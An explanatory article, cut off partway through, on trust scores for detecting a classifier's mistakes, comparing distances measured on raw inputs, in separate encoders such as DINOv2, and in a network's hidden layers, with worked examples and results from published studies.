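# Trust scores for detecting a classifier's mistakes: measuring distance outside the network or in its hidden layers

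## The trust score and the two ways of applying it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example scans into healthy and diseased. Even a very accurate classifier makes mistakes, and its wrong answers have the same form as its right ones. The trust score is a number that helps to tell them apart. It compares the distance from the input to known examples of the predicted class with the distance to known examples of the nearest other class. If the other class is closer, the prediction is worth checking. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and Gupta, 2018) introduced the score for uses such as sending doubtful decisions to a human operator or detecting when new data have drifted away from the training data.

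The trust score depends on where distance is measured. Two photographs of the same dog, one in sun and one in shade, are far apart when compared pixel by pixel. Inside a neural network that has learned to recognise dogs, the lists of numbers that represent them may be nearly identical. Choosing to measure distance in one of the classifier's hidden layers rather than outside it can therefore change whether a particular prediction is judged trustworthy.

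### Detecting mistakes

Misclassification detection means ranking a classifier's predictions so that the wrong ones gather at one end, without knowing the true labels. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether one can predict if a trained classifier will err on a particular example it did not see in training. They separated this from the question of whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. The two problems overlap because a classifier that has only the classes "cat" and "dog" is bound to misclassify a truck, so detecting that the truck is unfamiliar also detects a mistake. But the same classifier also misclassifies some cats, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss all of these mistakes.

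Using the ranking in practice means deciding whether to accept or reject each prediction, which is how Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) treat the problem in *DOCTOR*. The two possible errors are rejecting a correct prediction and accepting a wrong one. A stricter threshold on the score lets through fewer wrong predictions but rejects more correct ones. The right threshold depends on how much work a human check takes and how much harm a mistake does, so most researchers leave it open and measure only how well a score ranks predictions.

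### A network as a chain of layers

A deep neural network is a chain of functions. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, write it as

F(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)) …))

Each function is a layer. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds a fixed offset to each result and then applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An image enters the chain as a list of pixel values, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one.

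Each of these lists is a representation of the input. Let φₗ(x) be the list that layer l outputs, and let φ₀(x) be the input x itself. The numbers in φₗ(x) are the layer's activations. Early layers are those near the input, and late, or deeper, layers are those near the output. Chen and colleagues give the common intuition that early layers pick up elementary patterns, while late layers carry more abstract features that are more informative about the class.

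At the end of the chain stand the logits, one raw score per class. The penultimate layer is the layer that feeds them. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results, so that class k, with logit zₖ, receives

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. The classifier predicts the class with the largest pₖ.

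### The probability as a baseline

That largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is an obvious candidate for a detector and requires no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel made it the standard baseline in 2016, and it remains so. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still compares newer scores with it. In that paper's main comparison of image networks, MSP and two closely related scores performed best on all but one dataset.

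A network can nevertheless be confident and wrong. One of several reasons is that softmax exponentiates the raw scores (logits), which turns modest differences between them into near-certainties. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%, and logits of 4 and 0 give it 98%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

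Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the stronger result that, in almost every direction, a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each. Any straight line outward from the origin eventually stays in one unbounded region, where the logits change at constant rates. In general those rates differ between classes, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the top class's softmax probability approaches 1. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, though Hein and colleagues note that moving outward in this way can still produce such predictions for them.

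Even when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, one in twenty of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence will be wrong. In one analysis in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, about 600 images per run had an MSP of at least 0.90, and 15 of those predictions were mistakes. That error rate, about 2.5%, is lower than the 10% implied by a probability of 0.90.

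Neural networks are no longer always overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer image classifiers and found that the newer ones tend to be underconfident on data like their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number before the softmax, reduced the gap to under 2 points.

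Such corrections matter less for misclassification detection, however, because they repair the level of the probabilities (their calibration), while detection depends on their order. If a network assigns 99.9% to its correct predictions and 86% to its mistakes, the 86% is far too high but still usable as a warning. The digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel gave its mistakes an average probability of 86%, yet MSP separated them from the correct predictions very well. When Chen and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their own image classifier, its ability to rank correct predictions above mistakes stayed essentially the same.

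### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct predictions that a detector accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts, as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct predictions score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 and two wrong ones score 0.90 and 0.60. Only one of the six possible pairs is in the wrong order (0.70 against 0.90), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

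For MSP, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Even with a high AUROC, a detector can raise many false alarms when mistakes are rare. The MNIST classifier got 169 of its 10,000 test images wrong (1.69%), so a detector that wrongly flags just 5% of the correct predictions raises about 490 false alarms, nearly three times the number of mistakes. Because AUROC doesn't account for how rare mistakes are, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does. With mistakes as the class to detect, this area was 48% on MNIST, compared with 1.7% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.

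Jiang and colleagues drew precision-by-percentile curves instead of using either number. To see how well a score picks out trustworthy predictions, they sorted the test predictions by score, discarded everything below some percentile and computed the classifier's accuracy on the rest. At percentile 0 nothing is discarded, so the curve starts at the classifier's overall accuracy. At percentile 80 only the top fifth remains, and accuracy should be higher if the score is useful. To see how well the score picks out mistakes, they sorted in the opposite order, discarded the most trusted predictions first and plotted the error rate among the rest. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a perfect detector would put all the mistakes in the least trusted tenth, so its curve would reach 100% at percentile 90.

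Such curves show where in the ranking a score does well, which a single AUROC does not. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper and published its reviews, pointed out that a score at the 90th percentile does not mean 90% accuracy, and that the percentiles seemed to come from the test set itself. A user with one new prediction has only a raw ratio and no test set to rank it in. The reviewer also advised against the word "trust" because the score does not depend on the person who is supposed to trust it. The name stuck, but it is best read as a label for a ratio of distances.

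### The algorithm

Computing the trust score requires a trained classifier of any kind and a reference set, which is a set of labelled examples to measure distances to. The reference set is often the training data.

1. Divide the reference set by true label, so that each class has its own pool of examples.
2. Thin out each pool. For every example, find the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains k examples of its own class. Where examples crowd together this radius is small; for a loner it is large. Remove the fraction α of the pool with the largest radii. What remains is the class's high-density set.
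3. For a new input x, find the distance to the nearest remaining example of every class.
4. Take the class h(x) that the classifier predicted. Among all the other classes, find the one with the smallest distance, and divide that distance by the distance to the predicted class.

In symbols, with H(c) for the high-density set of class c and d for the distance to its nearest member,

trust score = d(x, H(nearest other class)) / d(x, H(predicted class))

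The method thins the pools once, before scoring any predictions. Each prediction then requires one nearest-neighbour search per class. A score of 1 means that the predicted class and its closest rival are equally far away, and a score above 1 means that the predicted class is closer. A score below 1 means that a plain nearest-neighbour rule applied to the thinned pools would have chosen a different class from the classifier. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as a check of the classifier against a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. They also proved that, under conditions on how the classes are arranged in space, a high score implies that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score implies that it disagrees.

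Because the score is a ratio, multiplying every coordinate by the same constant changes nothing. It also behaves sensibly in the situation that Hein and colleagues worried about. By the triangle inequality, the distances to two classes can never differ by more than the greatest distance between any two reference examples. If x moves ever farther from the reference set, both distances grow while the gap between them stays bounded, and the ratio tends to 1. Where softmax drifts towards certainty, a trust score computed on the raw inputs drifts towards a tie. (In a hidden layer there is no such assurance about inputs that are merely far away in pixels, because the network decides where they land.)

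Step 2 is there because one bad example can distort a nearest-neighbour distance. If a dog is mislabelled as a cat, it sits among the dogs, and correctly recognised dogs nearby appear close to the cat class. The mislabelled dog is far from the other examples labelled as cats, so its radius is large and the filter removes it. However, the filter keeps a tight cluster of k or more mislabelled examples, since their radii are small. It may also remove a rare but genuine kind of cat, which makes correct predictions for that kind look less reliable than they are.

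The number k only sets how local the estimate of crowding is. The theory allows a wide range of values, and Jiang and colleagues used 10 throughout. (An example counts as a member of its own ball, so with k = 10 the radius reaches the ninth neighbour.) The fraction α sets how much of each class the filter removes. With 1,000 examples in a class and α = 1/8, it removes 125. The right amount depends on how noisy the data are, so Jiang and colleagues chose α by cross-validation, trying 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on and checking each value on data they had held back. In the final version of the paper, they skipped the filter for the larger image datasets. They also sped up the searches by compressing high-dimensional data to 20 numbers per example with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

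The available software differs from this description in small ways that matter when reading other people's results. In the code that Google (2018) released, filtering is off by default, and k has no effect unless the user turns it on. The code also measures the distance to the second-nearest example of each class rather than the nearest, presumably so that a reference example does not get a distance of zero to itself. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the guide to a version that the software company Seldon maintains, describes a choice between the density filter of step 2 and a filter that works on the whole reference set at once, removing examples whose neighbours mostly carry a different label. The reference page for the same software, Seldon's *alibi.confidence.trustscore*, lists separate k settings for the filter (10 by default) and the scoring distance (2 by default). A report of "a trust score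 with k = 10" may therefore be ambiguous.

None of the four steps uses the classifier's probability. The code repository, also called *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, lists the inputs as the labelled training examples and the classifier's "hard predictions", meaning its predicted labels without probabilities. If two classifiers call the same image a cat, one at 51% and the other at 99.9%, the image gets the same trust score for both, provided the distances are measured in the same space outside the networks. This discards useful information, since MSP separates correct from incorrect predictions quite well. But it also makes the trust score a separate check on the classifier, because a score based on the reference set and the geometry can be low even when the network is confident.

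### The same score in a hidden layer

In the four steps, x can be any kind of list. In the first version of the paper, posted in May 2018, Jiang and colleagues described two ways of applying the score. One can treat the classifier as a black box and compute the score without using its inner workings, or treat it as a white box and compute the distances in an intermediate representation, such as a middle layer of a deep network. The published version is more general and allows the distances to come from any representation of the data.

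The formula for layer l replaces x by φₗ(x) and leaves the rest alone:

trust score at layer l = d(φₗ(x), Hₗ(nearest other class)) / d(φₗ(x), Hₗ(predicted class))

To compute the score at layer l, one runs every reference example through the network up to that layer, stores the activations and uses them to filter out low-density examples. The high-density sets have the subscript l because the filtering must be repeated at each layer. An example far from others in pixel space may be close to many of them in a later layer. The nearest other class can also change with the layer, but the predicted class stays the same because it comes from the network's final output. With l = 0, the formula gives the score on the raw input.

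Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the test point is (0, 0). The nearest example of the predicted class is at (0.5, 2), and the nearest example of another class is at (1.5, 0). The distance to the predicted class is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 and the distance to the other class is 1.5, so the trust score is 1.5/2.06 = 0.73. A score below 1 means the other class is closer, which is a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

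A single ReLU layer with weights of 1 and 0.1 leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second tenfold. In that layer's output, the test point stays at (0, 0), the example of the predicted class moves to (0.5, 0.2) and the rival stays at (1.5, 0). The distance to the predicted class falls to √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54, and the score becomes 1.5/0.54 = 2.8. The prediction now looks safe, although the input, the predicted label and the reference examples haven't changed.

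| What the layer does | Distance to predicted class | Distance to other class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw input) | 2.06 | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Halves the second coordinate | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Shrinks the second coordinate tenfold | 0.54 | 1.50 | 2.8 |
| Shrinks both coordinates tenfold | 0.206 | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| Shrinks the first coordinate tenfold | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

It does not take a tenfold change to tip the balance. Shrinking the second coordinate by a little under a third already brings the score to 1. Shrinking both coordinates equally has no effect, so what matters is which directions a layer compresses relative to the others. (In a real reference set the nearest examples themselves may also change when the space does; here they are taken to stay the same.)

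Which score is better, 0.73 or 2.8, depends on what the second coordinate measures. If it measures the brightness of a photograph, which has nothing to do with the animal in it, the layer was right to suppress the distance of 2 along that coordinate, and the warning in the raw space was a false alarm. But if the coordinate measures something that separates the two classes, and the network has wrongly learned to ignore it, the prediction may well be a mistake. The hidden layer has then removed information that could have revealed it, so a score computed there can be distorted by the same error it is supposed to detect. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the score can't show which one applies.

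Raw inputs have a similar problem. If one column of a table holds income in dollars and another age in years, income will determine nearly every distance. Seldon's guide warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features differ greatly in scale, and says that the score works best with a low to medium number of dimensions. For images, it suggests first compressing the data with PCA or an autoencoder, a separate network trained to compress an input into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. This is still black-box use, because the learned representation does not come from the classifier being examined.

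White-box use requires choosing a layer. Jiang and colleagues had ten intermediate layers to choose from in Inception-v3, an image network, and found that deeper ones generally did better. Some later software treats a representation as the normal input. For example, *Trust*, in the Python library scio, compares distances from "an input representation" to calibration samples, which it groups by class, removing outliers from each group.

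### Levels of access

The scores one can compute depend on how much of the classifier one can see. With label-only access, one sees only the predicted class. With output access, one also sees the probabilities or logits. With access to the internals, one can also read the hidden layers' activations.

The black-box trust score needs only the predicted label from the classifier, plus a reference set of labelled examples. Someone who rents a classifier over the internet may never see its training data, and then has to get those examples elsewhere. MSP needs no examples, but it does need the classifier's output probabilities. The white-box trust score needs both a reference set and access to the network's internals.

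Papers disagree about which of these levels count as "black-box" and which as "white-box". Chen and colleagues call a method "blackbox" when it has access to the full vector of output probabilities. Granese and colleagues also make the probabilities available in their "Totally Black Box" setting, and their "Partially Black Box" setting lets the user send gradients back through the network to change the input slightly. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reserve "black-box" for models whose generated text is the only output available, and put probabilities and logits in a middle category, "gray-box". *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), another survey of uncertainty in language models, has no middle category and counts probabilities and logits as white-box.

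| Source | Label or answer only | Probabilities or logits | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | black-box | no separate term | white-box |
| Chen and colleagues | no separate term | blackbox | whitebox |
| Granese and colleagues | no separate term | Totally Black Box | white-box |
| Kang and colleagues | black-box | gray-box | white-box |
| *The Origins of Stochasticity* | black-box | white-box | white-box |

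Articles thus differ on whether access to the same vector of probabilities counts as black-box, grey-box or white-box. "Black-box" is the term most likely to mislead a reader interested in trust scores, because it can mean access to only the predicted label in one article and to a full set of probabilities in the next. When an article reports that a white-box method beat a black-box one, the black-box method may have been MSP or a classifier trained on the output probabilities, not a trust score on raw inputs.

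The level of access also affects which comparisons are fair. Anyone who can read a network's hidden layers can also read its probabilities and compute MSP with almost no extra work. A white-box trust score therefore has to improve on MSP, or add something to it, to justify storing activations for a whole reference set. Someone who sees only labels cannot compute MSP, so their alternative to a black-box trust score may be no score at all, and even a mediocre ranking could be useful.

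## The case for measuring distance outside the classifier

Black-box use requires only a label from the classifier, so it works even when the hidden layers are missing or inaccessible. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, has no hidden layers, and neither does logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the inputs directly into probabilities. A neural network behind a paid interface does have hidden layers, but its customers can't read them. Distances measured outside the network also stay the same when a supplier replaces it with a newer version, whereas stored activations from the old network become useless and someone has to run the whole reference set through the new one.

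Besides being convenient, measuring distance outside the classifier may reveal mistakes that distances in a hidden layer miss, because the layer may have discarded the information needed to detect them.

### Independent errors

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much the choice of space can matter in a related problem, finding wrong labels in a training set. They deliberately mislabelled 3% of the images in copies of CIFAR-10, then scored each image by the share of its nearest neighbours that carried a different label. They changed only the space used to find the neighbours, keeping the labels and scoring method fixed. In one test, where most of the wrong labels turned dogs into cats, neighbours from the penultimate layer of a network trained on the corrupted labels gave an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than guessing. Neighbours from DINOv2,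 an image encoder trained without human labels, gave 0.967.

The corrupted network had learned to place many of the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so they looked normal in its hidden layers. But when Dey and Islam trained the same architecture on correct labels, its features reached 0.995, better than the outside encoder. Measuring distance in a network's own layers can therefore work very well when training was sound, but poorly for detecting errors the network was trained on. This problem is probably smaller for mistakes on new inputs, because the network was not trained on them.

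Distances inside a network may also carry much the same information as its probabilities. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), combining confidence with the distance between an image's features and the average features of each class did not detect errors better than confidence alone. The paper suggests this may be because, in a well-trained network, the features of confidently classified images lie close to those averages. However, the rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, and the paper did not test this explanation or a trust score.

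A trust score catches more of a classifier's mistakes when the rule it relies on makes its own mistakes independently. Suppose a ten-class classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and a trust score below 1, meaning the two disagree, counts as a warning. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they give the same wrong answer on only about 0.1% of inputs (0.1 × 0.1 / 9), so the warning catches about 99% of the classifier's mistakes. It is also triggered on the 9% of inputs where the classifier is right and the rule is wrong, so nearly half of the warnings are false. If the two give the same wrong answer on half of their mistakes, the warning catches only half. Real cases lie in between, since a blurred or ambiguous image is hard for almost any method.

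Measuring distance outside the classifier doesn't make the reference set independent of the training data. If the same data serve as both, a misleading pattern the classifier learned from those data may distort both its predictions and the trust score.

### The experiments on tabular data

Jiang and colleagues tested the black-box score on five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets kept by the University of California, Irvine. For each dataset they used a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. In each of several runs, they randomly split the data into two halves with the same mix of classes, built the trust score from one half and evaluated it on the other. They then averaged the precision-by-percentile curves over the runs.

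They compared the trust score with the classifier's own confidence and with a baseline called the nearest-neighbour ratio, which divides the distance to the second-nearest class by the distance to the nearest and ignores the classifier's prediction. If an input lies at distance 1 from the cats, 2 from the dogs and 5 from the horses, this ratio is 2 whatever the classifier predicts. The trust score is also 2 if the classifier predicts "cat", but it falls to 1/2 if the classifier predicts "dog". The two scores are identical whenever the classifier picks the nearest class, so any difference between their curves comes from predictions where it picks another one. The baseline therefore shows how much of the trust score's success comes from recognising easy inputs.

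The trust score's curves were consistently higher than those of both baselines across the datasets and all three kinds of classifier, both for identifying correct predictions and for identifying mistakes. The first version of the paper also tested small neural networks trained to predict the classifier's mistakes from the input features, the classifier's confidence or both, and the trust score did better than these too. These results are good evidence that the method works for classifiers other than neural networks, but weaker evidence about why it works. A nearest-neighbour rule can follow curved boundaries between classes that logistic regression cannot, so in some of these tests the rule may simply have been the better classifier.

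A broader test was less favourable to the trust score. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, compared their own method with the trust score and six other methods on 125 UCI datasets, and the trust score often fell below MSP on individual datasets. They write that it beats MSP in many cases but warn that it may give no improvement, or even do harm, when the data have many dimensions. Their own method also does not use the hidden layers. It starts from MSP and learns a correction from the raw input and the output probabilities, so it requires output access.

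Distances can be converted into a probability even if only the label is available. In *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation*, Chouragui, Cohen and colleagues (2023) use half the difference between the two distances as a quick measure, instead of their ratio. If the nearest other class is at distance 2 and the predicted class is at distance 1, the measure is 0.5. Moving the input by less than 0.5 changes each distance by less than 0.5, so the predicted class stays nearer. They then fit a function that converts this measure into a probability that the prediction is correct, which a raw trust score does not provide. Across several datasets and kinds of model, these probabilities were more accurate than those they obtained by calibrating the models' own confidence. However, their aim was calibration, and more accurate probabilities do not necessarily rank predictions better by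 how likely they are to be correct.

### The trouble with pixels

A column in a table usually means something on its own, but a single pixel hardly does. In a black-and-white image, the digit 1 might be a vertical stroke 20 pixels long and one pixel wide. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels off and 20 on, so the distance between the two images is √40, or 6.3. Adding an eight-pixel bar at the top of the original stroke makes it a 7, but the distance is only √8, or 2.8. If the shifted 1 and the 7 were the nearest examples of their classes, a correct prediction of "1" for the original image would get a trust score of 2.8/6.3 = 0.45, which would be a false alarm.

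The problem is milder with real handwriting, because strokes are thicker and a reference set of 60,000 digits usually contains a well-aligned match. In photographs, position, lighting and background all vary, so a close match in pixels is rare. The guarantee Jiang and colleagues proved also weakens as the number of independent directions in the data grows.

The simplest remedy is PCA. Reducing each image from 784 pixels to 20 numbers discards much of the pixel noise, and Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score still performed well on MNIST afterward. But PCA selects directions by how much the data vary along them, without using the labels. If photographs differ more in brightness than in the shape of an animal's ears, PCA keeps the information about brightness and may discard the information about ear shape.

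### A separate autoencoder

An autoencoder can learn curved patterns that PCA cannot. Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to MNIST* works through an example with its Alibi software:

1. Train the classifier. Seldon used a deliberately simple one that connects the 784 pixels directly to ten output probabilities. It was right on 88.62% of the test images.
2. Train a separate autoencoder on the same images, without labels, to compress each image to 64 numbers.
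3. Keep only the encoder, the half that does the compressing. Encode all 60,000 training images and store them by class.
4. Encode each test image, measure the distance to the fifth-nearest example in each class and compute the trust score from these distances.

The five images with the lowest trust scores among the first 1,000 test images were all misclassified, and in each case the nearest other class was the correct one. Clearly written 1s had the highest scores. Seldon also looked for images with a classifier probability between 80% and 90% but a trust score below 1, and found several overconfident mistakes among them. When ranking correct predictions, the trust score typically gave higher precision than the classifier's probability.

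This classifier has no hidden layers, so white-box use was impossible. Nearest-neighbour matching usually gets well over 90% of MNIST digits right, so the rule used to check the classifier was probably more accurate than the classifier itself. The precision curves average only two random splits, and the autoencoder had already trained on the images held out in each split, though not on their labels. The example shows how to apply the method, but not whether the score would help a good modern classifier.

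### A pretrained encoder

A third option is to use an encoder that others have already trained on a very large collection of images. The best current example is TrustVLM, which Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* to detect the mistakes of vision-language models. These models, of which CLIP is the best known, convert both images and text into lists of numbers in a shared space. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a seaplane". A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and the model predicts the class whose phrase is most similar to the photograph.

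TrustVLM adds a check that compares images with images. For each class, it passes 16 labelled photographs through a vision encoder and averages the results into one prototype. When the vision-language model has predicted a class, TrustVLM encodes the new image with the same vision encoder and computes the cosine similarity to the prototype of that class. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles.) The final score is a plain sum:

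TrustVLM score = MSP + similarity to the predicted class's prototype

Suppose the model calls one dog a seaplane with probability 0.9 and correctly labels another dog with probability 0.7. MSP ranks the mistake higher. Now suppose the first image has a similarity of 0.1 to the seaplane prototype, and the second has a similarity of 0.6 to the dog prototype. Adding similarity to probability gives 1.0 for the mistake and 1.3 for the correct prediction, so the correct prediction ranks higher.

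Unlike the trust score, TrustVLM needs the top probability as well as the predicted label. It also replaces the nearest example with an average and never measures the distance to a rival class. An image that closely resembles two prototypes therefore still gets a high similarity, although its trust score would be near 1, which indicates doubt. This may partly explain why similarity alone, with an average AUROC of 0.77, did worse than MSP. Adding MSP takes the rival classes into account, because softmax compares all the classes. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's visual features, which captures the class's spread as well as its average. They report that as few as 10 images per class are enough.

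On ten datasets of flowers, food, satellite images and other subjects, MSP had an average AUROC of 0.822. The best TrustVLM variant, which uses DINOv2 as its encoder, averaged 0.8695 over three random choices of 16 photographs per class, and the choice made almost no difference. One photograph per class was enough to beat MSP. But on two of the datasets, pet breeds and car models, the gain was only about 0.001.

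Only part of the average gain comes from going outside the model. CLIP makes these predictions without training on the labelled photographs, so the prototypes supply information it never had. Dong and colleagues also built a white-box variant, with prototypes from CLIP's own image encoder, which achieved about half of the improvement, reaching 0.847. A variant with another outside encoder, MoCo v2, reached 0.844, slightly less than CLIP's own. Using an outside encoder was therefore not enough by itself, and the best variant's advantage seems to come from the quality of DINOv2.

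### Does the encoder fit the task?

An outside encoder may not separate the classes as the task requires. An encoder trained on everyday photographs might place two medical scans side by side because they show the same organ, even though only one is healthy. The trust score would then be close to 1 for both, whatever the classifier predicted.

The car models show a mild form of this. Dong and colleagues compared how well image similarity and text similarity tell a matching class from a different one. Image similarity gave the larger gap in about 98% of cases on flowers but in only 43% on cars. Doubling its weight in the score raised the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.980 on flowers and lowered it from 0.821 to 0.798 on cars. Choosing the right weight requires labelled test cases from the task, because the encoder alone doesn't determine it. Pet breeds fit the explanation less well, since image similarity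 gave the larger gap in 70% of cases there and still added almost nothing.

An encoder's suitability also depends on what it is meant to detect. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that DINOv2 places corrupted images so close to ordinary ones that nearest-neighbour distances hardly reveal the corruption. This is a failure if the goal is to detect a dirty lens, but it could be an advantage for catching the classifier's mistakes. If dirt makes the classifier mislabel a dog as a cat, an encoder that is unaffected by the dirt may still place the image among the dogs.

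The reference images also have to suit the test data. Dong and colleagues tried TrustVLM on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images tend to show each type of bird against a particular background. TrustVLM's advantage over MSP narrowed when its prototypes came from those images. With prototypes from the test data, where this bias is weaker, TrustVLM reached an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.767 for MSP.

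### Is it just a second classifier?

If an encoder does separate the classes well, one could object instead that its own answers should be used, since it can classify the images with a few labelled examples. Dong and colleagues tested this too, by adding probabilities computed from the DINOv2 prototypes to CLIP's and using the sum to choose the class. The table shows the resulting accuracy alongside the gain in detecting CLIP's original mistakes.

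| Dataset | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of TrustVLM | CLIP's accuracy | Accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.859 | 0.951 | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| Satellite images | 0.764 | 0.855 | 42.1% | 83.6% |
| Textures | 0.798 | 0.886 | 44.4% | 71.6% |
| Scenes | 0.779 | 0.838 | 62.6% | 72.2% |
| Human actions | 0.860 | 0.902 | 65.2% | 77.1% |
| Food | 0.845 | 0.885 | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| General objects | 0.870 | 0.905 | 93.3% | 97.0% |
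| Aircraft | 0.726 | 0.756 | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| Pets | 0.899 | 0.901 | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Cars | 0.820 | 0.821 | 65.6% | 65.8% |

Detection improved most where the prototypes would have corrected many of the answers, and least on pets and cars, where they would have corrected almost none. On flowers, the combined classifier is nearly perfect, so it would be odd to use the prototypes only to flag CLIP's mistakes. Food is the clearest exception, because the prototypes hardly improved accuracy there but still made the ranking noticeably better.

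If a user is free to change the predictions, it is usually better to use the photographs to correct them than only to check them. The error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds, was 18.9% with MSP, 16.8% when the prototypes only checked CLIP's answers, and 11.2% when they also helped choose the answers.

The objection is weaker when the user cannot change the predictions, as with a medical device approved in a fixed form or a decision made by another organisation. A corrected classifier also still makes mistakes, and these were harder to rank, with an AUROC of 0.843. The objection applies to hidden layers as well, because every trust score checks the classifier against a nearest-neighbour rule. Unlike hidden layers, though, an outside encoder may support a much better classifier than the one being checked, and a high AUROC then mostly reflects the encoder's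 quality.

### A fair comparison

A fair test of whether distance is better measured outside the classifier or inside it would hold nearly everything else constant. Both scores should be computed for the same predictions, since a change in accuracy also changes which mistakes there are to find. They should use the same reference images, filter and formula, and either both or neither should include MSP. Any layer, encoder or weight should be chosen using data kept apart from the final test. The experiment by Dey and Islam comes close to this design, though it concerns training labels rather than predictions.

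The quality of the representation is harder to control. DINOv2 learned from far more images than most classifiers do, so if it outperforms a small network's hidden layer, the reason could be its training data rather than its independence. One remedy would be to train a second copy of the classifier on the same data from a different random starting point, and measure distance in the same layer of each. The copies would be about equally good, so a higher AUROC in the second copy would suggest that independent errors help. The second copy's predictions would also provide another baseline, which is to flag an input whenever the two networks disagree. A trust score from outside the classifier should at least beat that baseline.

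## The case for layers near the output

A network that labels a dog correctly in both sun and shade has to remove most of the difference in lighting somewhere in its layers. By the last few layers, most of the detail irrelevant to the label should be gone, so distances there should depend mainly on class. Unlike an outside encoder such as DINOv2, these layers were also trained on the task's own labels.

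The end of the network also has a simple geometry. Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations plus a constant, zₖ = wₖ·φ(x) + bₖ, where wₖ is the list of weights for class k. The network therefore prefers class j to class k whenever

(wⱼ − wₖ)·φ(x) + bⱼ − bₖ > 0

This condition describes one side of a flat boundary. If a network labels all its training images correctly, such a boundary must separate the images of any two classes in the penultimate layer. Early layers don't have to separate the classes this way, because later layers still can.

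But two images on the same side of a boundary can still be far apart. Suppose the network labels an image a cat if its first coordinate is positive and a dog if it is negative. A cat at (1, 0) is then 10 away from a cat at (1, 10) but only 2 away from a dog at (−1, 0). The network classifies all three correctly, yet with the other two as references, the first cat has a trust score of 2/10 = 0.2. The case for late layers therefore assumes that training pulls each class together more tightly than correct classification requires.

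### Ten layers of Inception-v3

The most direct evidence comes from the May 2018 version of the trust score paper, in which Jiang and colleagues tested the score on Inception-v3. They sampled 20 of the network's ImageNet classes, using 10,000 images to build the reference set and 4,000 to test the score. They computed the score at ten intermediate layers, using PCA to reduce the data to 20 numbers per image.

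Deeper layers generally gave higher precision, both for picking out correct predictions and for picking out mistakes. The results appear only as precision-by-percentile curves, without numbers, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

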